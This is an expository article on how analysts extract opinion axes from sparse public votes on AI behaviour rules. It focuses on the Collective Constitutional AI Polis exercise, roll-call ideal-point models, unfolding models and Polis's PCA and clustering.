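# Latent dimensions of public opinion on how AI systems should behave

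## Public votes on rules for AI behaviour

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to follow rules of conduct, which the companies have mostly written themselves. Since 2023, a few organisations have asked members of the public to help by showing them short proposed rules and recording who agrees with which. One exercise can produce tens of thousands of votes, too many to read individually, so analysts summarise them, often as a map with one or two axes on which each voter has a position.

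It is unclear what those axes measure. An axis could reflect a real disagreement about how AI systems should treat people, or it could reflect the usual disagreements between political parties, applied to a new subject. It could also reflect voting habits. Some people agree with almost anything, and some vote on ten rules while others vote on a hundred. Either habit can place voters far apart on a map when their opinions hardly differ.

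In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, ran an exercise on how the public could set rules for AI behaviour. Anthropic already trained Claude with its own method, Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles (the "constitution") guides the training. Anthropic's employees had written that list. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives the reasoning behind the partnership: if written principles can steer a model, the public can steer it by writing the principles.

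*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports three runs of a process for writing guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Each run had more than 1,500 participants and nearly 100,000 votes. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, groups without expert training gave input on guidelines for AI.

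### Voting on Polis

Anthropic and its partner used Polis, an open-source web application for gathering opinions from large groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how a Polis conversation works. The convener writes a prompt and can add a few "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. If they find a view missing, they can write a new statement for others to vote on, though in some conversations a moderator must accept it first. They can vote on as many statements as they like and leave at any time.

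*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes the statements as "atomic", meaning that each covers one small piece of a larger problem. This makes the votes easy to count, but voters can't qualify their answers. Someone who would agree unless the user is a child can only vote agree, disagree or pass.

Polis shows statements in an order that is only partly random. It computes a priority for each statement, and statements with a higher priority are more likely to come up next. Priority rises with the share of agree votes so far and with how far a vote on the statement would move someone from the centre of the opinion map, and it falls with the share of passes. A statement with no votes gets a ninefold boost, which fades as votes arrive. Polis multiplies these factors together and squares the product. Two statements in the same conversation can therefore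 collect very different numbers of votes, partly because of how earlier participants answered.

### The Collective Constitutional AI exercise

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used the survey company PureSpectrum to recruit 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. To take part, people had to select generative AI in two screening questions, one about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and one about news they had read in the last four months. In pilots without this screening, many submissions were off-topic or garbled.

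Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weak support because the screen was much stricter than having heard of ChatGPT. It required participants to have recently read about generative AI and talked about it, so they probably followed the subject more closely than the average American.

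The first participants saw 21 seed statements under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, and the team wrote the others to cover a range of views. The team tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Few people would be expected to oppose "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Disagreement was more likely over "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and "The AI should protect free speech and not engage in censorship", which applied even to potentially harmful or offensive content.

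The team doubted that the seeds materially affected the outcome, since later participants would mostly have seen one another's statements. This is plausible for the final list of rules, but less so for any axis of disagreement. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that the opinion groups did not agree on, one placing the common good above individual rights and one placing individual liberty above collective welfare. Both are seeds, so the researchers wrote at least some of the statements that split the participants.

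On this version of Polis, participants had to cast 30 votes before they could submit a statement, or vote on everything available if there were fewer than 30. The team added this rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense. Participants still submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation removed about three quarters of them, leaving 275. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a post published eight months before the paper, adds that the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria fixed in advance. Its moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or too badly phrased to follow. They also removed rules that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of removing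 them. Any axis found in the votes therefore reflects opinion only on the statements that remained after moderation.

Participants cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. The team kept the rules that both groups tended to accept and merged similar ones to produce the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Anthropic trained a model on these principles.

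### How full the vote table is

Any axis is computed from the vote table, which has one row per participant and one column per statement. Polis codes an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0, and leaves the cell empty if the participant never saw the statement.

Most cells in the table of votes are empty. With 1,002 participants and 275 statements, the table has 275,550 cells, and the 38,252 votes could fill at most 13.9% of them. The true share may well be lower, because some votes may have gone to statements that the moderators later removed. In a table of all 1,127 submitted statements, the same votes would fill 3.4% of the cells.

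Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, and the same figure appears in both Anthropic documents. However, the published totals of 38,252 votes and 1,002 participants give an average of about 38. Dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements gives about 34, so the reported figure looks like a mislabelled average of votes per statement. It could also be based on a larger count of participants, from before the team removed invalid ones, but none of the three documents includes such a count.

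A vote table this empty is normal for Polis. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several public consultations, and the same division gives the share of filled cells in each. All the consultations below ran on Polis except the one on the future of Europe, which ran on Make.org, a similar platform.

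| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes | Votes per participant | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green 2050 | 126 | 371 | 14,341 | 114 | 31% |
| Collective Constitutional AI, after moderation | 1,002 | 275 | 38,252 | 38 | at most 14% |
| Uber regulation in Taiwan | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 26 | 13% |
| Improving Bowling Green | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 111 | 12% |
| Austrian climate consultation | 1,756 | 1,039 | 133,048 | 76 | 7% |
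| Operation Marching Orders | 6,289 | 2,160 | 536,923 | 85 | 4% |
| Collective Constitutional AI, all submissions | 1,002 | 1,127 | 38,252 | 38 | 3% |
| Future of Europe | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 16 | 0.4% |

Participants in Operation Marching Orders each cast more than twice as many votes as participants in the AI exercise, but filled only 4% of their table of votes because there were 2,160 statements.

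Finding an axis is harder than these percentages suggest, because analysts compare how the same people voted on different statements and so need people who voted on both statements in a pair. If the votes in the AI exercise had fallen at random across the 275 statements, about 14% of participants would have voted on any given statement, and about 2% (0.139 × 0.139), or some 19 people, on both statements in any given pair. Two participants picked at random would have voted on about five of the same statements. The real overlap must have been more uneven, since Polis shows some statements more often than others and people who left early never saw statements added later.

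Participants also differ widely in how much they vote. According to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), often up to a third of the voters in a Polis conversation vote on only one statement, frequently their own, while a few vote on hundreds. In the AI exercise, the 30-vote rule stopped people from posting a statement and leaving straight away, but it set no minimum for those who never tried to post.

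### What an axis is

An axis, or latent dimension, is a line on which voters and statements have positions chosen to account for many votes at once. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026), for example, places the debate over AI safety on a line from "progress" to "precaution". The stances run from development without regulation, through self-regulation by industry and regulation by government, to a permanent ban on AI beyond some level of capability. A person who accepts one stance will probably tolerate those near it but not those far from it, so one can make a fair guess at opinions the person never gave by knowing roughly where they stand on the line.

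In that illustration the line had a name from the start, but with a vote table the analyst must first find out which votes go together and then decide what the resulting line is about. In the following invented example, the four rules are shortened versions of seed statements from the AI exercise, the five voters are fictional, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| Voter | No racist or sexist remarks | Protect free speech | Prioritise marginalised communities | Individual liberty over collective welfare |
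|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | agree | – |
| Ben | agree | – | agree | disagree |
| Chloe | agree | – | pass | – |
| Dev | – | agree | disagree | agree |
| Eli | agree | agree | – | agree |

Ana and Dev voted opposite ways on free speech and on marginalised communities. Ben and Dev voted opposite ways on marginalised communities and on liberty. Dev and Eli agreed on every rule they both voted on. These four voters can be placed along a single line, with Ana and Ben towards one end and Dev and Eli towards the other. Everyone who voted on the rule against racist remarks agreed with it, so a vote on that rule does not help place the voter. Chloe cannot be placed because she agreed with that rule and passed on the only other rule she saw.

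The line also helps predict the missing votes. Ana never voted on the liberty rule, but she would probably disagree with it, because Ben, who is near her on the line, did. Dev would probably agree with the rule against racist remarks, because everybody else did. The table cannot confirm either guess or show what the line means. The line might run from equality to liberty, or from one political party to another, and the thirteen agree and disagree votes would look the same.

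Such an axis is useful partly because a majority can hide a split. A rule with 70% support may be mildly popular with everyone, or nearly all of one camp may support it while most of the other opposes it. A developer looking for rules that people can accept across their divisions needs to know which is the case, and that requires identifying the divisions first. An axis also makes disagreement easier to describe, because one sentence about which opinions tend to go together can summarise much of the information in 275 separate percentages.

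Analysts also use axes to predict the votes that people never cast. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a common way to handle a table of votes that is mostly empty. The software learns positions for people and statements from the recorded votes, then uses those positions to estimate the missing votes. Lequeu and colleagues show how this can go wrong even when it seems fair. If one group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another group does the reverse, a model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups treats the groups equally but erases their disagreement.

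In tests on real consultations, Lequeu and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a method predicted individual hidden votes and how well it preserved the statements' approval rates (an R² of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They also calculated a range of approval rates for each statement that the recorded votes made plausible. No method kept more than 95% of the statements within their ranges on any consultation. This comparison assumes that the people who voted on a statement resemble those who did not, and Polis's way of choosing statements gives some reason to doubt that. The results are still a reason not to treat predicted votes as if people had cast them.

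### What the data record about the voters

An analyst needs to know which party each voter supports to test whether an axis runs from one party to the other. Neither Huang and colleagues' paper on the AI exercise nor Anthropic's post mentions the participants' party or ideology. The paper names four attributes: age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues explain that they could not include race because they depended on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics. The team published the votes in a public repository and linked a file of anonymised demographics, and the post lists the same four attributes when it introduces the file.

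A standard Polis export would not show which political party participants support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* lists the fields recorded for each participant, including a numeric identifier, the opinion group and counts of votes and comments. An outside identifier, which could link a participant to survey answers held elsewhere, is included only if the person producing the export requests it. Neither document mentions party, so it was probably not part of the exercise, although the survey company may have had information about its panel that the team did not publish.

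The team tested the finished models for political ideology by comparing their answers to survey questions with those of liberal and conservative Americans. This test does not show how the participants themselves voted. The team chose not to break down the votes by any demographic attribute, partly for privacy and partly to avoid seeming to speak for particular groups.

Huang and colleagues nonetheless suggest that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides". They found broad agreement on most statements, but they could not check whether it crossed party lines because they had no record of each voter's party. Giving an axis from this table a partisan name therefore requires an argument from the wording of the statements or evidence from another source.

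## Placing voters on a scale with roll-call models

Political scientists have long faced the same task with legislatures. In a roll call, every member's vote is recorded, and a session of the US Congress produces hundreds of them. In 1985 Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published NOMINATE, a method that uses these records to calculate a position for each member. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) describes it as perhaps still the most widely used measure of where members of Congress stand. Roll-call models like NOMINATE calculate the kind of positions that the previous section assigned by eye when it put Ana at one end of a line and Dev at the other.

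### From distance to a probability

The models assume that people vote for whichever outcome is closer to what they want. Suppose a voter's ideal point on the line is x. If a proposal passes, policy ends up at a, and if it fails, policy ends up at b. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, let the voter's dissatisfaction grow with the square of the distance and add random noise for everything that the line leaves out:

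utility of yes = −(x − a)² + noise

utility of no = −(x − b)² + noise

Both expressions contain −x², which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

difference = 2x(a − b) − (a² − b²) + noise

The voter chooses yes when this difference is above zero. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the combined noise, gives the standard ideal point model:

P(yes) = F(βx − α), where β = 2(a − b)/σ and α = (a² − b²)/σ

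F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with F(0) equal to one half. It is either the normal or the logistic curve, depending on the type of noise. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, note that the choice of curve makes little difference with legislative votes.

The discrimination, β, is positive if the yes outcome lies to the right of the no outcome, so that support rises from left to right, and negative if support falls. Its size grows with the gap between the two outcomes and shrinks with the noise. When β is zero, a proposal has the same support everywhere on the line, so we can't infer a voter's position from their vote on it.

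The number α controls overall support. A voter at zero says yes with probability F(−α), so −α is the statement's intercept. Gerrish and Blei call the intercept "popularity" and the discrimination "polarity". The older names, "difficulty" and "discrimination", come from item response theory, which uses the same formula in educational testing. There x is a pupil's ability and α is the difficulty of a question.

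A voter at x = α/β, called the cut point, is equally likely to vote yes or no. Substituting the definitions of α and β gives (a + b)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes. We can estimate this midpoint from the votes, but not a and b themselves, because two outcomes that are far apart with a lot of noise can produce the same α and β as two close outcomes with little noise. The model can therefore show where a rule divides people, but not how radical the rule is.

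With two dimensions, each voter has two coordinates and each statement has two discriminations:

P(yes) = F(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ − α)

In two dimensions, the cut point becomes a line across the map, and the two discriminations set its angle. If β₂ is zero, the line is vertical and only the first coordinate matters. Low-rank models use the same basic step of multiplying a voter's numbers by a statement's numbers. Each extra dimension adds one number per voter and one per statement. For the 1,002 participants and 275 statements of the AI exercise, the model would have 1,552 unknowns in one dimension and 2,829 in two. A separate test is needed to determine whether the votes can support the second dimension.

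### Two rules and three voters

Take two of the shortened rules from the earlier example and give them invented parameters. "Protect free speech" has β = 2 and α = 1, so its cut point is at 0.5 and support rises steeply to the right. "No racist or sexist remarks" has β = −0.5 and α = −3. Its cut point is at 6, far beyond any likely voter, and support falls only slightly from left to right. Put Ana at −1, Chloe at 0 and Dev at 1. With the logistic curve, the model gives these probabilities of agreeing:

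| Voter | Ideal point | Protect free speech | No racist or sexist remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 5% | 97% |
| Chloe | 0 | 27% | 95% |
| Dev | 1 | 73% | 92% |

On free speech, for example, Ana's βx − α is 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, and F(−3) is about 0.05. If each voter takes the likelier option, only Dev agrees on free speech, but all three agree on racist remarks.

In practice the ideal points are unknown, and each new vote shifts them. Suppose that Ana's earlier votes put her at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that she is probably somewhere between −2 and 0. Her most probable position after one more vote depends on the vote:

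| Ana's next vote | Predicted probability | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees on free speech | 95% | −1.02 |
| Agrees on free speech | 5% | −0.55 |
| Agrees on racist remarks | 97% | −1.00 |
| Disagrees on racist remarks | 3% | −0.88 |

The expected votes barely change her position on the scale. An unexpected vote for free speech moves her almost half a unit towards Dev. A vote against the rule on racist remarks is even less likely but moves her only about a quarter as far, because that rule has low discrimination, meaning that people at both ends reject it at almost the same low rate.

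The size of the shift also depends on how much the analyst already knew about Ana. If she had voted so often that her standard deviation was 0.2, the surprising vote for free speech would move her only to −0.92. If she had hardly voted and her standard deviation was 1, the same vote would move her past the middle of the scale, to 0.25.

### Fixing the sign, scale and origin

Other positions would have fitted the same votes equally well. Shifting every voter one unit to the right and raising each statement's α by its β changes no prediction, because β(x + 1) − (α + β) is still βx − α. Doubling all the ideal points and halving all the discriminations also changes nothing, and neither does reversing the signs of both, which swaps left and right. *Legislators*, an online tutorial on fitting these models, works through all three cases. Collecting more votes can't distinguish these solutions, because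 each possible vote has the same probability under all of them.

Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing the positions of two well-known senators, such as Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. Alternatively, the analyst can require the ideal points to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which fixes the origin and scale, and then choose the sign of one legislator or one vote to set the direction. In two dimensions the map can also rotate, so analysts need six restrictions, which they can get by fixing both coordinates of three legislators.

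A public vote on AI rules has no participants like Kennedy or Helms whose known positions can anchor the scale. The practical choice is to set the mean of participants' positions to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and to use a statement to fix the direction, for example by giving "Protect free speech" a positive β. Zero is then the position of the average participant in that exercise, who may not be neutral more broadly, and two people who score 0 in different exercises could hold quite different opinions. Moving the origin also changes the statements' intercepts, which can change a ranking of rules based on them.

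### NOMINATE and the Bayesian model

NOMINATE also assumes that voters favor the nearer outcome, but satisfaction falls with distance from the ideal point along a bell curve instead of a parabola. Satisfaction at distance d is proportional to exp(−w²d²/2), and the software estimates w and the height of the curve from the votes. The two curves nearly coincide close to the ideal point, but farther away the parabola keeps getting steeper while the bell curve flattens out. A voter far from both outcomes is therefore almost indifferent in NOMINATE, with a probability of voting yes near one half, but almost certain to choose the nearer outcome in the quadratic model.

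As a result, odd votes by extreme members count for less in NOMINATE. Clinton and Jackman (2009) acknowledge this advantage in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, but they prefer their own model. They also doubt that even a large set of votes contains much information about both of the curve's constants.

The methods also estimate positions differently. In *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, Poole, Lewis and colleagues describe a three-step cycle. The software estimates the roll-call parameters with the members' positions fixed, then the members' positions with the roll-call parameters fixed, and then the constants of the bell curve. It repeats the cycle until the estimates correlate at 0.99 or better with those of the previous round. This yields one best-fitting position per member. To get a margin of error, the analyst has the software simulate new votes from the fitted model and estimate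 everything again, preferably at least 50 times.

The Bayesian model of Clinton and colleagues produces a range of plausible values for every unknown. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before considering the votes, and then uses the votes to narrow it. A computer draws thousands of sets of ideal points and vote parameters in proportion to how probable they are. Since every draw ranks all the members, the analyst can count how often a given member holds a given rank. In the US Senate of 1999–2000, Susan Collins had a 98% chance of being the 50th senator from the left. The 33rd senator, whose vote could decide whether the Senate overrode a presidential veto, was much harder to identify because 22 senators had some chance of holding that rank and none had more than 12%.

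Drawing so many samples is slow on large tables. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that still gives standard errors.

The two methods give nearly the same ideal points when there are many votes. Clinton and colleagues fitted both to votes in the 1999–2000 House of Representatives, and the two sets of ideal points correlated at 0.996. Their one-dimensional model classified 89.9% of individual votes correctly, and 1,007 of the 1,073 roll calls had a discrimination parameter clearly different from zero.

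NOMINATE used only 871 roll calls from that House because by default it discards any vote in which the losing side has under 2.5%. It also discards members who voted fewer than 20 times. A lopsided vote has a cut point beyond nearly everyone, so it gives little information about where most members stand. If the vote is unanimous, the fit keeps improving as the cut point moves further out, so there is no finite best estimate. The Bayesian model can keep lopsided votes because the prior keeps the estimates of their parameters finite.

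The threshold for excluding lopsided votes is a compromise. Poole and colleagues warn that a 10% cutoff would remove votes that separate extremists from moderates, while a 1% cutoff would keep votes with almost no information. Clinton and colleagues kept more of the lopsided votes, which let them distinguish among the most liberal Democrats better than NOMINATE could.

In the AI exercise, the average statement received about 139 votes. NOMINATE's default setting would drop a statement with that many agree and disagree votes if three or fewer people opposed it. The rule against racist remarks might well be dropped this way. Dropping such statements is reasonable when the aim is to find an axis, but a developer looking for rules that everybody accepts would want to keep them.

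### Rules that both ends reject

In both models, a cut point has a yes side and a no side, but some rules don't divide people that way. On the line from progress to precaution described earlier, a proposal for government regulation of AI would appeal to people near the middle, while people who want no regulation and people who want a permanent ban would both vote against it.

The derivation shows why the standard model can't represent this pattern. The x² terms cancelled because the voter compared two definite outcomes, and in a legislature the outcome of a no vote is usually the status quo. A statement on Polis has no alternative to compare it with. If participants agree with statements near their own view and disagree with distant ones, the x² term remains, and support peaks at some point on the line and falls on either side.

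Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that survey respondents, judges and legislators can all give the same answer for opposite reasons. In February 2019, for example, the House passed a spending bill to avoid a government shutdown. Many conservative Republicans opposed it because it had too little money for a border wall, while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and some other left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did too little to shrink immigration detention. A standard model uses only the votes, so voting with Republicans moves Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position towards theirs. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, they report that after more than 540 votes, a version of NOMINATE ranked her among the most conservative House Democrats, at the 86th percentile.

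One remedy is to keep the standard model but allow for protest votes. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) does this for the same Congress, and Ocasio-Cortez moves from the 47th percentile to the 3rd, counting from the liberal end.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead change the shape of the curve. They use the generalized graded unfolding model, which psychologists developed for survey statements that people can find too weak or too strong. The model splits "disagree" into two hidden answers, disagreeing from below and disagreeing from above, and splits "agree" the same way. It then adds the probabilities of the two hidden answers behind each observed answer. The resulting curve for "agree" is a hump. One parameter sets its centre, others set its width, and a discrimination parameter sets how steeply it falls.

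Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, reach a similar curve from the spatial model by placing the yes outcome between two no outcomes. In a simple version with equal slopes on both sides, the formula is:

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − l)) + exp(k(x − u)))

Here l and u are the midpoints between the yes outcome and the no outcomes below and above it, and k sets the steepness. With k = 3, l = −1 and u = 1, a voter at 0 has a 91% chance of agreeing, and voters at −2 and 2 each have a 5% chance. If u moves far to the right, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary S-shaped curve, so the standard model is a special case.

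In the generalized graded unfolding model, the hump is symmetric. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) questions this using a public survey on immigration. One item proposed a conditional path to legal status for undocumented immigrants. Republicans could object to the path and Democrats to the conditions, but not necessarily in equal numbers, and the paper judges that a more flexible unfolding model suits the item better. A rule such as "The AI should give medical advice only with a warning" has the same structure. Some people would reject the advice and others the warning, and a disagree vote wouldn't show which.

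For most voters, switching to an unfolding model changes little. In the House of 2019, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model classified 95.3% of votes correctly, against 95.2% for one-dimensional NOMINATE. For Ocasio-Cortez and her three closest allies, the figures were 98.1% and 96.5%. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes from the standard model, the two methods' ideal points had a correlation of 0.997. They also simulated votes with two dimensions to test whether their model was merely picking up a second axis, and it recovered the first axis much as NOMINATE did. Lei and Rodriguez compared 18 Houses from 1987 to 2022. After a penalty for complexity, their model fitted better than the standard one in all of them, and better than Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's in all but four.

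The added flexibility makes estimation harder because a disagree vote can now be evidence for either end of the line. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery had hundreds of votes per legislator, and they still had to run several linked simulations in parallel to keep the estimates from settling on the wrong end. A Polis participant who rejected three moderate rules could belong at either extreme. Only votes on more one-sided rules would show which, and the participant may never have seen any of those rules.

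### From legislators to the public

Legislators are unusually easy to place because their voting records are nearly complete. In the 1999–2000 House, 440 members cast 444,326 votes on 1,073 roll calls, or 94% of the possible votes. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) describes this as normal for roll-call data, where nearly all lawmakers vote on all bills. In the AI exercise, the share was at most 14%. A one-dimensional model would have about 172 votes per parameter for the House, but at most 25 for the AI exercise, and fewer if passes are excluded.

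A rough calculation shows how the uncertainty in a voter's ideal point depends on the number of votes they cast. It assumes the logistic model, a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and statements whose parameters are already known. It also assumes that each statement has a discrimination of 1 and a cut point exactly at the voter's position, where a vote is most informative. After n votes, the posterior standard deviation of the voter's ideal point is then about 1/√(1 + n/4).

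| Votes cast | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | ±1.05 |
| 38 (average in the AI exercise) | 0.31 | ±0.60 |
| 1,073 (a full record in the 1999–2000 House) | 0.06 | ±0.12 |

For an average participant near the middle, the range of plausible positions would include about 45% of the other participants. Statements that better distinguish between positions would narrow this range, and statements that nearly everyone accepts would widen it. An ideal point estimated from 38 votes can separate people at opposite ends of the scale, but it is a poor basis for ranking people who are close together.

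With so few votes, the prior also matters. Clinton and Jackman tested this on *National Journal*'s claim that Barack Obama was the most liberal senator of 2007. The magazine had selected 99 key votes, but Obama, who was campaigning for president, had cast only 66. As Clinton and Jackman made their prior on the roll calls vaguer, his estimate moved from −1.37 to −1.84 and its standard deviation doubled. The probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from 11% to 23%, still far too low to support the claim. John McCain had cast only 44 votes, but his rank barely changed because his record was less extreme. Most participants in the AI exercise probably cast fewer votes than either senator, so the most extreme positions on a map of the public are the least reliable.

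Errors in the ideal points also carry over into later analyses. *Attenuation Bias* (2025) warns that regressions that use an estimated latent variable as a predictor give biased results, because the variable is measured with error and its scale is arbitrary.

The public may be easier to model than Congress in one respect, because participants in a Polis conversation have no party leaders pressing them to vote together. Clinton and colleagues explain that a model of Congress that leaves out this pressure makes the parties look further apart than their members' real preferences are. However, Polis participants may recognise a phrase such as "marginalized communities" as belonging to one political side and respond to that more than to the rule. The model would include this shared reaction in its estimates of their ideal points, just as it includes the effect of party discipline in Congress.

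A harder problem is that ordinary people's opinions show less constraint than legislators' do, meaning that knowing a few of them is a weaker guide to the rest. *Describing the Data*, a chapter of an online book on US public opinion, fits the Bayesian model to survey respondents twice, once with 29 questions on health policy and once with 53 on other issues. The two sets of ideal points correlate at 0.65, so people who are conservative on one set of issues are often, but not always, conservative on the other. Some of the gap between 0.65 and a perfect correlation must be measurement error. Supporters of the two parties also overlap far more on both scales than Democrats and Republicans in Congress do.

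Even in Congress, a single axis fits some people badly. Gerrish and Blei's one-dimensional model of the 2009–2010 House fitted 98% of all votes but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed military action abroad. The model places such people closer to the center, although their opinions on particular issues are strong and consistent. If the public has a larger share of them, an ideal point near zero is hard to interpret. It might belong to a moderate, to someone who holds firm views from both sides, or to someone like Chloe, who cast too few informative votes to move her estimate away from the prior.

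Estimated positions also depend on the subject and setting of the votes. Meisels and colleagues note that ideal points estimated from different kinds of data, such as roll calls, donations and campaign platforms, agree only weakly among politicians of the same party. A participant's position on AI rules may therefore be a poor predictor of their general politics.

Analysts can partly make up for missing votes by adding information about the voters. Clinton and Jackman used each senator's party and home state in the prior, which made the estimates more precise, especially for senators with short or extreme records. An analyst could use the demographic attributes from the AI exercise in the same way, but the gain would be small if those attributes predict little about opinions on AI. Party might predict more, but an analyst would have to obtain it, and including it in the prior would pull the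 estimates for members of the same party together. The estimates could then no longer serve as an independent test of whether the axis follows party lines.

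## Finding axes in a mostly empty table with low-rank models

Roll-call models use a theory of how people vote to derive a formula that multiplies the voter's ideal point by the statement's discrimination. Low-rank models use the same kind of multiplication without assuming anything about outcomes or distances. Fitting one means finding a few numbers for each person and a few for each statement whose products come close to the recorded votes. Online shops and film services use the same technique, known as collaborative filtering, to guess what a customer will like from other customers' ratings.

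### One number per voter and one per statement

The invented voters from the first section show how this works. The table below codes each agree as 1 and each disagree as −1, and leaves out Chloe and the rule on racist remarks for now. Every voter and every statement has one number, shown in parentheses. Each cell is the voter's number times the statement's number.

| Voter | Protect free speech (1) | Prioritise marginalised communities (−1) | Individual liberty over collective welfare (1) |
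|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (−1) | −1 | 1 | −1, predicted |
| Ben (−1) | −1, predicted | 1 | −1 |
| Dev (1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eli (1) | 1 | −1, predicted | 1 |

The seven numbers reproduce all nine recorded votes and fill the three gaps. Ana never voted on the liberty rule, but the model predicts that she would disagree, because −1 × 1 is −1.

A table has rank one if every cell is the product of one number for the voter and one for the statement. It has rank two if each cell needs the sum of two such products, with two numbers per voter and two per statement. "Low rank" means that the sum of a few products comes close to the values in the table. In the AI exercise, a rank-one model would replace 275,550 cells with 1,277 numbers.

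Products alone can't reproduce the votes on the rule about racist remarks. Ana and Dev both agreed with it, and no number gives 1 both when multiplied by −1 and when multiplied by 1. The usual solution is to add an intercept for each statement. The rule about racist remarks then gets an intercept of 1 and a multiplier of 0, so the model predicts that everyone agrees with it.

Real votes never fit this neatly, so analysts choose the numbers that minimize the total error. They have to decide how to measure error and what to do with the empty cells, and both decisions can change the resulting axis.

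### How Polis draws its map

Small and colleagues, who include the developers of Polis, describe its calculation. Polis drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise bunch up in the middle of the map. It then fills each empty cell with the average of the recorded votes on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is 0.4, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4.

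Polis then runs principal component analysis. It subtracts each statement's average from its column, so the cells it had filled in with that average become zeros. Each participant is a point in a space with one dimension per statement. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out the most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. Each component has one weight per statement. To place a participant on the map, Polis multiplies each of their centred votes by that statement's weight and adds up the results, once for each component.

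This is also a low-rank model. It predicts each cell as the statement's average plus two products, but it counts errors over the whole table, including the cells that Polis filled in. Those cells made up most of the table in the AI exercise.

For the four voters above, ignoring the seven-vote minimum, the first component has weights of 0.54 for free speech, −0.64 for marginalised communities and 0.54 for liberty:

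| Voter | Free speech, centred | Marginalised communities, centred | Liberty, centred | Position | Position after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.33 | 0.67 | 0 (filled) | −1.15 | −1.41 |
| Ben | 0 (filled) | 0.67 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −1.41 |
| Dev | 0.67 | −1.33 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Eli | 0.67 | 0 (filled) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Dev and Eli never disagreed, but Eli lands less than half as far from the centre because a filled cell adds nothing to his position. Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying each position by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the participant voted on. The last column shows the corrected positions. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is 2.7.

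Small and colleagues took the square root in this correction because the plain ratio overreacted to a participant's first few votes. They acknowledge that the factor may still be too large early on, since Polis tends to show people the statements with large weights first. They had also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as votes, which brings the factor close to 1 in heavily moderated conversations. Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 statements in the AI exercise, so if the bug was still there in 2023, the average participant's factor would have been about 1.1 instead of 2.7.

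Polis forms opinion groups by applying k-means clustering to the map. The method starts with k centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the amount of data it sends to the display. It then tries sorting these clusters into two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to members of their own group and far from the nearest other group. The best number of groups can change back and forth as votes arrive, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

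The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind the software, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to detect groups and that k-means is "very limited" in the patterns it can find. However, k-means is fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

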